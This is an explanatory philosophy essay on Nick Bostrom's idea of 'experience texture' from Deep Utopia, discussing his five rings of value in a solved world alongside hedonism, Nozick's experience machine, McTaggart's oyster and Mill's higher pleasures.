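# Experience texture in Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia

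## The five rings and the problem they answer

Experience texture is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for what an experience contains apart from how pleasant it is, such as beauty perceived or a truth understood. The term comes from *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World*, which Bostrom published in March 2024. The book concerns a future in which technology has gone about as well as it could, and asks what would then make a human life worth living. Bostrom's reply has five parts, which he calls "five rings of defence", as Cuthbertson reports in *AI and the meaning of life*, an article for The Independent. In order, the rings are:

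- hedonic valence, or how good or bad an experience feels;
- experience texture;
- autotelic activity, which people do for its own sake;
- artificial purpose, a goal someone adopts in order to have something to strive for;
- sociocultural entanglement, meaning purposes that arise because other people or traditions call for one's own involvement.

### A week of fictional lectures

Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and ran it until it closed in April 2024. He is best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about how advanced AI might lead to disaster. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes instead that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well.

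*Deep Utopia* is an odd book. Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that an older, fictional Bostrom lectures for a week while students interrupt, the lights fail and a dean cuts him short. The book includes handouts and assigned readings. One reading, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, is about a fox who wants to improve the world and never gets very far. Another is about a space heater that inherits a fortune and gradually becomes superintelligent.

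The book also does not defend a central thesis. Bostrom told the podcast host Greenberg (2024), in *The path to utopia*, that he had designed it as an experience, to put readers in a position to think for themselves. Some group, perhaps in an AI laboratory or a government, may one day have to decide what sort of future to aim for, and he would like its members to have read something first. Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* criticizes him for building up to a question and then running out of time, and for surveying possible answers when he could have made specific predictions. So the five rings are best read as a list of values that might survive, and Bostrom offers no proof that they would be enough.

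He also sets aside most of what people worry about with AI: the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), the governance problem (keeping people from using such systems for war or oppression) and the question of how to treat digital minds that may have moral status. He told Greenberg that most effort should go into reaching a good future at all, but that somebody should at some point ask "What then?"

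Some reviewers object to the starting point. Chace finds a world without problems implausible because every challenge people have met so far has uncovered new ones. Smith, in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, asks whose utopia it would be and faults Bostrom for neglecting class. Both are reasonable complaints about a forecast. But Bostrom also compares the scenario to a particle accelerator, because its extreme conditions let a philosopher see what human values consist of. The objections matter less to this use, which only requires the world to be conceivable.

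### From lost jobs to lost hobbies

Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, where the walls were sausages and the sky rained cheese. People with full refrigerators more or less live there now, and it does not feel like paradise. Bostrom therefore considers more radical utopias, and Smith sets out the stages. The mildest utopia only improves culture and government. The second is a post-scarcity utopia, which has plenty of resources, though people still have to work to use them. The third is a post-work utopia, where nobody has to toil. The last two, the post-instrumental and the plastic utopia, are the most radical and give Bostrom his problem.

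Paid work is the first thing to go. Nearly a century ago the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people would be four to eight times richer and scarcely need to work. Bostrom guesses that people now work roughly 25% less. They spent most of the economic gain on consumption, much of it on positional goods, which people value as a way to outdo others. Two billionaires who each want the world's biggest yacht cannot both have it, however much the economy grows. A solved world, Bostrom's term for one in which technology and good governance have removed today's practical problems, would therefore still contain unsatisfied wants. But wanting a longer yacht is a reason to work only if working would get you one, and it would not once machines do every job better and more cheaply.

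Bostrom calls this loss of employment "shallow redundancy". In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he suggested that priests, politicians and prostitutes might keep their jobs for a while, since customers may want a human being even where a machine has the same abilities. For everyone else he recommends a leisure culture, in which schools and customs prepare people for the arts, sport, nature, games and conversation. Hammerton finds this part of the book persuasive, though Bostrom himself regards the problem as "relatively superficial".

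Bostrom's "deep redundancy" is worse because it affects hobbies too. Much leisure is partly a means to a result, as when people run to get fit or take evening classes to learn some Italian. In a post-instrumental condition, no practical end requires human effort. Tiny robots condition the body overnight, and an AI edits the new language into the brain. Chace adds shopping, gardening and collecting antiques to the list of pastimes that would start to feel pointless.

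Learning would probably be among the last activities to become unnecessary. Bostrom told Bi that to download a skill, a machine would have to read the present state of perhaps trillions of synapses, the connections between brain cells, and work out what they encode. It would then have to calculate how to add the new knowledge without damaging the old or changing the person too much, and make the physical changes. This would require a mature superintelligence, and until one exists, the best way to learn is still by reading and thinking.

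The problem extends even to parenthood. In a passage Cuthbertson quotes, Bostrom imagines an AI that is a perfect substitute parent, so any "DIY parenting" would slightly harm the child.

Purpose disappears along the way, at least in the demanding sense Bostrom described to Greenberg, where a purpose is something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's various abilities. Asking the AI would be a shortcut to nearly any goal of that kind.

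The last step makes minds themselves adjustable. In a plastic utopia people can reshape their bodies and their mental states at will, and Chace reports that Bostrom calls the second of these powers "autopotency". Anyone who felt useless could delete the feeling, but their life might be no less boring. Chace passes on Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who has rewired his brain to exult in carving chair legs and has carved hundreds of thousands of them. Peer's life is extremely boring even though he never feels bored, and no amount of rewiring changes that. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar worry, that the inhabitants might feel happy and full of meaning and be mistaken.

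Bostrom illustrates the predicament with an insect's exoskeleton, the hard shell that holds its soft parts in shape. Human souls have one too, he told Greenberg, made up of everything people have to do, such as earning the rent and brushing their teeth. Without it, perhaps only "pleasure blobs" would remain. Bostrom also uses that phrase in the book, for passive minds in a state of artificial contentment. The alternative he mentions there is being "bored out of our minds".

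### What each ring adds

In his interview with Greenberg, Bostrom begins with an empty slate and adds one good thing at a time. He first sets aside the removal of bad things such as disease and suffering, though he thinks it might be reason enough to want such a future. Astral Codex Ten instead presents the sequence as a series of replies to people with ever stricter ideas of what counts as cheating. People who object to artificial bliss are offered art, those who find art too passive are offered sports, and so on through the outer rings. The two readings treat plain pleasure differently, since it keeps its full value if the rings are additions but is an answer that failed to satisfy the objectors if they are replies.

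Bostrom clearly holds the second view, and he defends hedonic valence warmly. He says people find it easy to dismiss a population of blissed-out junkies, and they underrate how good such a life could be. He concedes that raw pleasure is an uninteresting topic for an intellectual, but says it may still be the most important single element in a good future. He thinks the most scornful might change their minds if they could sample the pleasures that mature technology would allow.

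Part of this is convincing. When people picture a life of pure pleasure, they tend to picture heroin, and they recoil from the squalor and withdrawal as much as from the pleasure. Bostrom's own example is a junkie on a flea-infested mattress in a dark room. Advanced technology would remove the squalor, and as *New Book Summary*, a reader's digest of the book, observes, pleasures would no longer need to leave a bitter aftertaste. The appeal to sampling is weaker. A sceptic who tries overwhelming bliss and comes back converted has learned what it is like, but the bliss may also have impaired the sceptic's judgment, and a change of heart is weak evidence when minds can be adjusted. Those who refuse to try it are hardly better placed to judge it, since they have never felt it.

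Even if the pleasure is as good as Bostrom thinks, the person on the mattress is not enjoying anything in particular. Experience texture gives the pleasure some content. Bostrom's examples are taking pleasure in beauty, in understanding truths and in admiring goodness. He points out that some traditional pictures of heaven have this form, with the blessed contemplating God's perfect goodness and feeling love and happiness as a result. He thinks a solved world could supply both pleasure and contemplation to an extremely high degree, and he counts the two as already "in the bank".

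A mind could have all of this while lying perfectly still. Autotelic activity, which is done for its own sake, adds action. Smith mentions sandcastles, birdwatching and witty banter among the pastimes Bostrom recommends. Such pastimes survive deep redundancy because their value lies in doing them. A robot could build a finer sandcastle in seconds, but that would not matter to a child who wants to build one.

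Some people want more than pleasant occupation. They want to try for something and possibly fail, and artificial purpose gives them that. Bostrom's example is golf. Nobody needs a ball to visit 18 holes in sequence, but a player who arbitrarily adopts that goal has something to strive for. If the goal were only to get the ball into the hole, the player could carry it there by hand or have the AI do it. So the goal has to include a restriction on the permissible means, so that the technological shortcut no longer achieves it. Mountaineers already set goals this way. A helicopter could put them near the top of many mountains, but they would not count that as a climb.

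In the interview with Greenberg, Bostrom combines this ring with the previous one. He asks why people in utopia should not engage in activities that are valuable in themselves, goes straight on to golf, and counts the two as a single addition. They often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A birdwatcher may have no target, and a golfer who dislikes every minute of the game may still be set on breaking 80.

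Astral Codex Ten doubts that sport would survive as well as Bostrom expects. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. With a perfect science of both, a computer could tell each competitor years ahead exactly how much they will lift, and if athletes had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best one. The review finds a possible remedy in zones that Bostrom suggests almost in passing, where utopia is suspended and no machine will rescue a climber who falls. It raises the possibility that people might also go there to give up their knowledge of genetics and training regimens, so that nobody in the zone understood either. That seems a fair extension of the golf rule, though players would have to give up much more than the option of picking up the ball.

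Another complaint is that such purposes are fake, since the ball does not need to go in the hole. Sociocultural entanglement is meant to provide real ones. In Bostrom's minimal case, A cares about B and wants B's preferences satisfied, and B happens to want A to do a certain thing personally. A now has a purpose that no machine can take over, because B would not get what B wanted if a machine did it. Bostrom admits that this is "a bit hokey", and Astral Codex Ten calls such arrangements gimmicky, at least where B adopts the preference just to give A something to do.

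The more ordinary examples are better. Cuthbertson gives the example of a gift made by hand to express a feeling for someone. Greenberg suggests a wedding speech, which would disappoint the couple if they learned that an AI had written it, however good it was. Similarly, on a larger scale, people who built robots to perform their ancestors' rituals would not have kept the tradition going. Bostrom suspects that there are many such reasons for action, which he calls quiet values, and that people overlook them now because urgent needs outshine them, as the sun outshines the stars at noon.

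It is harder to say whether these ties would hold. Bostrom told Bi that replacing a parent with a superior robot would lose the value of continuing an existing relationship, even if nobody could tell the difference. Together with his remark about DIY parenting, this implies that a parent who stays on might leave the child slightly worse off, which is an uncomfortable purpose to have. He also grants that AI companions could become better company than most people, in which case friends would need one another less. Ritual might weaken too. In Astral Codex Ten's scenario, a superintelligent population has worked out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, worship loses its point, and if one is, going to church becomes a routine duty.

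None of these difficulties affects pleasure or experience texture. Sport needs rules and an uncertain result, and purpose that comes from other people requires that people still want something from one another. But enjoying a landscape or understanding a proof requires only a mind capable of it, which a plastic utopia could certainly provide.

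## What experience texture is

Experience texture is everything in an experience except its hedonic valence, which is how good or bad it feels. Bostrom uses "pleasure" to mean positive hedonic tone, the pleasant end of hedonic valence. Someone who takes pleasure in beauty, truth or goodness has this good feeling and also what Bostrom, speaking to Greenberg, called "complex and rich mental content".

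In *Consciousness and Moral Status*, Shepherd describes the field of experience that a person regains on waking from dreamless sleep. It normally contains sights, smells and sounds, perhaps a song playing in the head, worries about the day ahead, and attention directed at a noise or a sore back. Two people who feel equally good could differ in any of these.

The definition depends on a narrow sense of "pleasure". Some people use the word for any experience worth having. In this broad sense, enjoying a proof and enjoying a hot bath are different pleasures, and texture cannot add anything to pleasure because it is already part of it. Van der Deijl (2018), in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, rejects the broad usage, and Bostrom must too if the second ring is to be separate from the first. Van der Deijl also argues that pleasure is not the only valuable thing in experience, but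 the definition does not depend on that claim. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a person, can agree that experiences have texture and deny that it matters.

### The object and the response

Contemplating God, as in one picture of heaven, is an example of such an experience. Bostrom told Greenberg that it combines "the thing being contemplated" with an emotional response to that thing.

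These two parts do not correspond exactly to texture and pleasure. What the blessed perceive of God belongs to texture, and their happiness belongs to valence. Their love belongs partly to each, because it feels good but is also an attitude towards someone, which distinguishes it from equally pleasant amusement. Shepherd finds it hard to say whether awe is a positive evaluation, a negative one, a mixture or neither. Evidently an emotion can have much character that its pleasantness does not capture, and texture has to include that character as well as the object.

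The response also has to be a response *to* the object. Someone who looks at a Vermeer while on a drug that produces bliss whatever they look at has bliss and sees a beautiful painting, but they are not enjoying the painting. They would feel the same in front of a wall. Bostrom's examples are all of people who take pleasure *in* something. Astral Codex Ten imagines a utopian who borrows Saint Teresa's ecstasy at the face of God and tries a different blend of blisses that afternoon. If the utopian gets the ecstasy without the vision, the experience lacks an object, which is half of Bostrom's structure.

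### Three readings

Bostrom's examples leave open what kind of content he means. It might be sensory richness, meaning the vividness, detail and variety of what a person perceives. Beauty is the example that best supports this reading. In *Letter from Utopia*, a fictional letter from possible future people, Bostrom asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss. His suggestions include a melody and a conversation on a vine-covered terrace on a starry night, both of which owe much to the senses.

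On this second reading, texture is cognitive or aesthetic content. Understanding a truth depends very little on the senses. A mathematician can follow a proof with closed eyes, and the experience is rich because of what the mathematician grasps. Texture in this sense also includes much of what people enjoy in art, since hearing how a fugue is built takes more than hearing the notes. The same letter mentions a mind "tracing the shapes of truth and beauty". Cuthbertson's article in The Independent gives the example of cognitive enhancement that opens up new kinds of appreciation for natural beauty or quantum physics.

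Admiring goodness also seems to require that the response fit its object. A man who admires a tyrant's cruelty as warmly as other people admire kindness may have a vivid experience, think complicated thoughts about the tyrant and enjoy himself throughout, but he is admiring the wrong thing. Heaven is the extreme case of fit, in which the response is love and the object is perfect goodness. Bostrom also told Greenberg that a solved world could provide "well-targeted" forms of contemplation. That suggests fit, because a target can be missed, though he may only have meant that the contemplation would be focused. In the same sentence he calls the contemplation clear, strong and sophisticated, which suits the other two readings equally well.

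The choice of definition would matter in practice to anyone redesigning their own mind in a plastic utopia. Ultraviolet vision would add sensory richness, a trained critic's ear for harmony would add aesthetic content, and ceasing to admire bullies would improve fit. Defining texture as cognitive or aesthetic content covers most of what Bostrom mentions and is probably the best default. But it does not explain why his third example is admiring goodness, when admiring power could be just as absorbing.

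### Telling texture apart from its neighbours

Bostrom's drug user on the mattress has pleasure and nothing else. The image is meant to show what the outer rings add, but each time Bostrom uses it, he compares the drug user's life with one that adds several things at once. With Greenberg, the alternative is a life of contemplating beauty and also playing games. In The Jeff Bullas Show's *Philosophy and AI*, a podcast episode about the book, it is a life of enjoyment, creative work, interaction with other people and full use of one's faculties. Listeners who prefer those lives may do so because of the games or the company.

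In a fairer test of texture, two people lie on identical clean mattresses in identical dark rooms, equally happy for equally long, with no after-effects. One feels drugged bliss that is not about anything. The other recalls a piece of music and delights in its beauty. Their experiences differ only in texture. This would be hard to arrange today, since the second person's happiness depends on the music, but it should be possible in a plastic utopia. Bostrom says on The Jeff Bullas Show that people there could turn up their capacity to take pleasure in things.

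Bostrom distinguishes the music lover's contemplation from activity, though someone might object that the music lover, unlike the drug user, is doing something. Contemplation does take attention, and Aristotle regarded it as an activity. But after adding contemplation to pleasure, Bostrom tells Greenberg that his utopia still has no "activity or pursuit or purpose". Activities have texture too. A climber feels cold rock and sees the valley far below, and a sufficiently good dream could contain all of that. The dreamer would have the texture of a climb without having climbed anything, so autotelic activity needs its own ring.

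Interestingness can be confused with texture because both sound like the opposite of dullness. Bostrom discusses it in connection with novelty, variety and complexity. In a passage from the book quoted by steve.blog (2024), he suggests that people value it because of an instinct to learn or explore, which led their ancestors to knowledge and skills. Novelty depends on what has happened before. Someone who watches their thousandth sunset as attentively as their first may have just as rich an experience, even though it isn't new.

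Bostrom also points out, in another passage on steve.blog, that interesting times are often horrible for the people who live through them. He tells The Jeff Bullas Show that the utopia most interesting to look at may not be the best one to live in, and that we should keep those questions separate. A visitor might find a colony of contemplatives extremely dull, but the visitor's boredom would not be evidence about what the contemplatives experience.

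### Hard cases

Grief can be as absorbing as any other experience, with detailed memories, love and a clear sense of what is gone. On the fit reading it has a lot of texture, since sorrow is the right response to a loss. But grief hurts, so it cannot be what Bostrom meant by content attached to pleasure. A sensible reading is that he was describing the combination he wants for utopia, and that texture itself can accompany pain. Otherwise a memory of a friend would lose its texture whenever it became painful. So more texture does not always make an experience better. For example, a migraine with elaborate visual disturbances has richer content than a plain headache, but that is no reason to prefer it.

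Watching a tragedy in the theatre mixes pleasure with pain, and Bostrom seems to want something like it. Hammerton reports that the pleasures of deep utopia would include intense experiences of "heartrending beauty". The phrase suggests some sadness, so some of the textures Bostrom hopes to preserve may involve a little pain.

Meditators sometimes describe the reverse, a state of great joy with almost no thoughts or images. Such a state has some texture, perhaps a sense of calm or spaciousness, but nothing to contemplate. By Bostrom's two-part account, it is closer to the drugged bliss on the mattress than to heaven, which will surprise anyone who regards it as the highest state a mind can reach. He can still value it for the joy. If it also has value that the joy does not explain, "complex and rich mental content" is a poor description of the source of that value.

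Kraut (2024) discusses "McTaggart's oyster", a creature with an even simpler mental life. It feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure. Kraut examines the thesis that after enough years, perhaps thousands, it would have more well-being than the best human life of normal length. The oyster's experience has about as little texture as the drug user's, but the drug user feels far better, so having little texture is different from having intense pleasure.

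Almost every experience has some texture, even drinking a cup of tea. Someone who likes Darjeeling and Lapsang Souchong equally well can still tell them apart, because Lapsang Souchong tastes of smoke. The pleasure is the same by assumption, so the difference is in texture. If any texture were enough for the second ring, a solved world could hardly fail to provide it, so Bostrom must have more in mind. Tea has some sensory content but gives the mind very little to grasp, unless the drinker knows a lot about tea. Texture is therefore a matter of degree, and Bostrom offers no scale for it. Anyone comparing a perfect cup of tea with a mediocre sonnet would first have to choose among the three readings.

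The most difficult case is a false proof. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. Kempe's readers had followed the steps and presumably enjoyed the moment when the argument came together. Later mathematicians proved the theorem, so those readers were wrong only in thinking they understood why it was true. If texture depends only on how things seem to a person, the false proof gave them as much of it as a correct one would have.

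### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could produce such moments on demand. Kraut summarises it as a device that gives a detached brain whatever illusory experience its owner chooses. The owner might choose the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not know it was an illusion while it lasted.

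Nozick used the example to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure matters. If hedonism were true, someone who could be sure of more pleasure inside the machine would have no reason to stay out. Nozick thought most of us do have reasons. We want to do things, and the experience of having done them is not enough. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

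None of these reasons is about texture. The machine would supply beautiful landscapes, apparent insights and feelings of love along with the pleasure, so someone who refuses it turns down all of them. If the refusal shows that something besides pleasure has value, that thing is outside experience. This would be as much of a problem for van der Deijl as for a hedonist. Experientialism is the view that only experiences affect how well a life goes, and he thinks its most plausible form is one on which experiences other than pleasure also have value. But the machine can provide those experiences too.

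The refusal may also be weaker evidence than Nozick supposed. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine they were already in the machine and could leave. Among those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to disconnect. Only 13% did when told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and about half did when told they were really rich artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people mostly prefer whatever life they take to be their present one. If he is right, this weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't support the case for texture, because texture was never part of the choice.

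To learn about texture, we would need a machine that leaves it out. Kelly Inglis has proposed something close, a "Universal Pure Pleasure Machine" that would connect everybody to pure pleasure with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of respondents thought it would be a good future. But the machine would also take away action, company and any contact with reality, so we can't tell how much the missing texture bothered them. A better survey would offer a choice between Inglis's machine and Nozick's, with equal pleasure in both. Even then, people might choose Nozick's because they imagine themselves doing things in it.

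### Whether understanding requires truth

In ordinary usage, nobody can understand why the earth is flat, because it isn't. If Bostrom's phrase "understanding truths" has its ordinary meaning, readers of Kempe's flawed proof lacked something that readers of a correct proof have, however similar the experiences felt. Texture would then depend partly on facts outside the mind. Bostrom's account of heaven is ambiguous in the same way, because "the thing being contemplated" could be God or only the idea of God. If God does not exist, the vision lacks one of its two parts on the first reading but is complete on the second.

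Bostrom thinks truth can matter even when nobody notices its absence. He told Bi that even an undetectable robot parent might be bad for anyone who cares about truth in relationships. But his claim was about relationships, and one can accept it and still treat texture as a purely inner good, with truth as a separate good that some experiences also have. This seems the better way to use the term, because texture is supposed to be part of an experience, and two experiences that are exactly alike from the inside should have the same texture. If a correct proof is worth more than Kempe's, that is because it is correct. Crediting the extra value to texture would make texture look more valuable than it is.

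The disadvantage of this choice is that it makes texture easy to fake. Astral Codex Ten notes that people often describe a drug trip or a mystical vision as the most meaningful experience of their lives, and expects that utopians could produce that sense of meaning directly in the brain. Even on the inner view, some fakes have less texture than others. Kempe's readers had detailed thoughts about maps and chains of colours, while someone with an artificial feeling of profundity may be convinced that everything makes sense without having any particular thing in mind. We can see that this person's experience has very little cognitive content without asking whether any of it is true.

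In Bostrom's three examples, a person living on texture alone loses different amounts. They lose least with beauty, since a melody in the experience machine is the same melody and just as beautiful. With understanding, the loss depends on the subject. A valid geometry proof is still valid in the machine, and the person could really understand it, but they would be wrong about nearly everything in their surroundings. They lose most with admiring goodness, since they might be deeply moved by a stranger who gives away a fortune to save a village, though no such stranger exists and nobody was saved.

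## Whether texture adds value that pleasure does not

Suppose a music lover has read about a new orchestra with a sound unlike any other and is looking forward to hearing it. Someone offers her exactly the pleasure she would have felt at the concert, but without the sound. In *Oysters and Experience Machines*, the philosopher Richard Kraut (2017) thinks anyone in her position would be deeply disappointed, because what makes the concert good is largely how the orchestra sounds.

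The example suggests a short argument against hedonism:

1. Two experiences can be equally pleasant and differ in texture.
2. In some such pairs, one experience is better than the other for the person who has it.
3. If pleasantness were the only thing that made experiences good, equally pleasant experiences would be equally good.
4. So something besides pleasantness makes experiences good.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a hedonist has to reject at least one of them.

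### Comparing a bath with a quartet

The first premise depends on pleasures as different as a hot bath and a string quartet belonging on one scale. Roger Crisp, a philosopher who defends hedonism, thinks they do. In his account, which Shepherd discusses, good experiences all share the property of being enjoyable, and people can rank them by how much they enjoyed them. If so, and if pleasure varies smoothly, the premise is hard to deny. If a tepid bath is less pleasant than the quartet, and adding hot water eventually makes it more pleasant, then at some temperature in between the two are equally pleasant.

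The philosopher Robert Solomon doubted that pleasantness can be measured on a single scale. He pointed out that winning a heated argument with a spouse can be fulfilling and painful at the same time. If such a mixture has no overall score, it will sometimes be meaningless to call two experiences "equally pleasant". But this is at least as much a problem for hedonists, who need to compare pleasures to say which of two lives is better.

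Kraut's example also assumes that the pleasure of music could exist without the music, and perhaps it couldn't. The premise doesn't need that assumption, because it compares two complete experiences, each with its own content.

### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill, one of the most famous hedonists, rejected the third premise, even though it looks like a definition of hedonism. Critics had called hedonism a doctrine fit for pigs. Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so one pleasure may be worth more than another of equal size.

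Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, he considered it the more desirable pleasure. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent, he considered it higher in quality. Mill held that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied" because he thought such judges would choose the pleasures of intellect, feeling, imagination and morality.

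Francis Hutcheson had offered a more detailed ranking of pleasures a century earlier. As Shepherd describes it, bodily pleasures are at the bottom, followed by those of beauty and knowledge, then those of company and of seeing other people happy, and moral pleasures are at the top. Bostrom's three examples of texture (beauty, truth and goodness) all rank above bodily pleasures.

G. E. Moore thought Mill had abandoned hedonism by counting the quality of pleasures. If quality counts, Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903), then something that is not present in all pleasures is good in itself, and pleasure is not the only good. Van der Deijl sees no contradiction in holding that only pleasures count and that some kinds count for more. But it is hard to explain why they count for more, because any explanation will mention something other than how good they feel. The philosopher Fred Feldman's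 character Porky, for example, spends his life having sex in a pigsty and enjoys it enormously. A hedonist who calls his pleasures low will probably point to his lack of human affection or respect, neither of which is a quantity of pleasure.

So Mill's appeal to higher pleasures does little to help hedonists. If higher pleasures feel better, the third premise stands. If they are worth more without feeling better, their content matters, and the only disagreement is about whether to call that view hedonism.

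Mill's test is also weaker evidence for texture than it seems. He attributed part of the preference to a sense of dignity. Someone who refuses to become a contented fool may dislike being a fool, which is a concern about what sort of person they are rather than what their experience is like. And people who have spent years learning to enjoy poetry are not neutral judges of whether it was worth the effort.

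### The oyster that outlives Haydn

McTaggart's oyster, which lives without pain and with very faint pleasure, separates pleasure from texture more clearly. J. M. E. McTaggart, a British idealist, described it in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence*, which was published after his death. According to Broad (1927), in the *Editor's Preface*, the later part of the volume, where the oyster appears, comes from the second of the five drafts McTaggart usually wrote, though Broad thought it unlikely that he would have changed much.

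McTaggart imagined a human life with a million years of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure, and held that a long enough oyster-like life would be a million times better. If each year of the oyster-like life adds the same small amount of value, the total eventually exceeds any finite number. McTaggart accepted this result, but most later writers use the case as an objection to hedonism. They often use Crisp's version, in which a soul waiting to be born chooses between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster that can live as long as the soul likes.

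Kraut considers four ways to resist McTaggart:

- The oyster has no idea of itself as lasting through time, so it has one good moment after another but never accumulates them.
- After some days or years, further pleasure stops being good for it.
- Each additional year is worth less than the one before, so the total approaches a limit that a good human life exceeds.
- Human goods belong to a higher order, which means that enough of them is better than any amount of the oyster's pleasure.

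He favours the last, and says that a student who writes a few A papers is a better student than one who writes any number of C papers. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Derek Parfit (2016) defends a strong form of the same idea, "lexical superiority", for whole populations. His problem resembles McTaggart's, but involves a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living rather than a huge number of dull years.

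Kraut says his ranking needs no further explanation, because he knows from experience what a mildly pleasant taste and the great goods of human life are like. Hedonists have a good reply. Kraut knows the taste, but nobody has experienced ten thousand years of anything, and people are bad at imagining large quantities. In an American survey, people offered about $80 on average to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and about $88 to save 200,000. Someone who tries to imagine the oyster's very long life probably pictures only a dull afternoon. They may also imagine getting bored, although the oyster never does.

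Using the oyster to support texture has a further problem. If texture has value of its own, adding it to Haydn's total makes that total larger but still finite, so the oyster still overtakes him, only later. Preventing this requires either a limit on what faint pleasure can add up to or Kraut's higher order of goods, and both are claims about how value accumulates over time. A person could accept the second premise of the equal-pleasure argument and still think McTaggart was right about the oyster.

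Crisp tries to remain a hedonist while denying that a long enough oyster's life would be better than Haydn's. He suggests that the oyster's life becomes more enjoyable as it gets longer but perhaps never as enjoyable as Haydn's. Van der Deijl finds this confusing, since feelings happen at particular times. If the oyster feels the same every day, each day adds the same amount of pleasure, and the total must eventually exceed any finite amount.

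### Perhaps richer content just pleases more

Hedonists have most reason to attack the second premise. Beautiful and absorbing experiences usually please people more than simple ones, and people continue to enjoy them in memory and conversation. So when a philosopher asks us to imagine two equally pleasant evenings, one at a concert and one in the bath, we may still imagine the concert as more pleasant.

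The reply is better than it first sounds, because one experience can be more pleasant than another without being more intense. In Crisp's example, a Debussy étude may be a better experience than the day's first cigarette, though the rush from the cigarette is more intense. He also imagines a woman who has just drunk a cool glass of lemonade and finished *Pride and Prejudice*. She may say that no amount of lemonade could give her as much enjoyment as the novel's wit and characterization did. A hedonist can therefore count everything that is good about Jane Austen as enjoyment.

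But the more differences in value we use enjoyment to explain, the less it resembles a feeling. If we call the novel more enjoyable because it is wittier and better written, regardless of how it felt to read, we are using the broad sense of pleasure that van der Deijl rejects. A hedonist who keeps to the narrow sense has to say that the novel felt better, but sometimes readers are glad to have read a novel that was a slog.

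To avoid the confusion, we can look for cases where the richer experience is *less* pleasant. Van der Deijl compares a meal of many small dishes that taste merely fine with a meal of only your favorite food. He thinks the varied meal might be the better experience, even though it is slightly less pleasurable. He also mentions people with Alzheimer's disease who seem stuck in joyful moods. They may feel more pleasure than many healthy people, but they have lost the ability to understand their experiences and connect them with one another.

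Kraut imagines a three-year-old who chooses an endless, perfectly safe experience of eating chocolate cake. She can choose again every two years, but she always chooses cake because she has known nothing better. Kraut says the fault lies in how narrow her experience is, and that fault would remain if the cake were real. Of these cases, this one is the easiest for a hedonist to explain away, since the child might discover greater pleasures if she grew up. The Alzheimer's case is harder, though our reaction to it surely includes sorrow about the illness and about what the family has lost.

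Ben Bramble, another hedonist, accepts that variety matters and tries to make it part of pleasure. He argues that a pleasure adds nothing to a person's life unless it introduces something new in how pleasure feels. He compares this with colour, since a small painting in many bright colours can be more colourful than a huge one in two drab colours. Van der Deijl replies that variety may make the meal of small dishes better, but it does not make the meal more pleasant in the way that extra colours make a painting more colourful.

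David Pearce offers a different explanation in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*. "Utilitronium" is hypothetical matter rearranged to produce as much raw bliss as possible. Pearce observes that the prospect of becoming it appeals to almost no one, and one reason he gives is that we expect to lose ourselves. The undifferentiated bliss would not seem to be our own, whereas people who became much happier but kept their memories and values would still feel like the same people. Yet nobody complains that an orgasm lasts too long or interrupts their sense of identity, and Pearce is not sure that the idea of an enduring self makes sense.

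If he is right, our coldness towards uniform bliss is little evidence about the value of texture, because it reflects our wish not to disappear. This weakens any argument that relies on picturing oneself as a permanently blissed-out blob, but it doesn't affect the orchestra example. The music lover who gets the pleasure without the sound is still herself, with her memories intact, and she still seems to have missed something.

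A determined hedonist can say that she has missed nothing of value and only thinks she has. That position is consistent, and it isn't very shocking when applied to one evening. It is harder to maintain for a whole life, because the hedonist must say that a life without beauty, understanding or affection is just as good as a life full of them if the pleasure is equal. I therefore think the second premise is plausible but well short of proved.

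### What people say they want

The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate have studied a related preference, for a "psychologically rich life", which they describe as one with a variety of interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. In a study published in 2020, they and their colleagues asked people in nine countries to choose between a happy life, a meaningful life and a psychologically rich one. The happy life was the most popular, chosen by roughly half to 70% of people in each country. Between about 7% (in Singapore) and 17% (in Germany) chose the psychologically rich life.

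The researchers also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted, and how their lives would have been different without it. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer.

So a minority want psychological richness enough to put it ahead of happiness. Psychological richness differs somewhat from texture because it belongs to a whole life and depends on variety and change, which puts it closer to interestingness. Someone attentively watching their thousandth sunset has plenty of texture but very little psychological richness, while someone whose year included a divorce, a flood and a new career might have the reverse. The survey also did not hold pleasure equal between the options, and it measured what people want, which may differ from what is good for them.

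### Whether texture is worth anything alone

Shepherd describes Koharu, an expert wine taster who used to love her work but now has flat affect, meaning that she feels almost no emotion. She can still tell an exquisite wine from a bad one and describe it accurately, but "there's nothing good about it". Shepherd concludes that her tasting has no value as an experience, because he thinks an experience has value in itself only if it involves feeling. He contrasts her with Saanvi, a tourist who knows little about art and weeps in front of a dark red Rothko. He considers Saanvi's experience highly valuable, though she makes no expert judgments.

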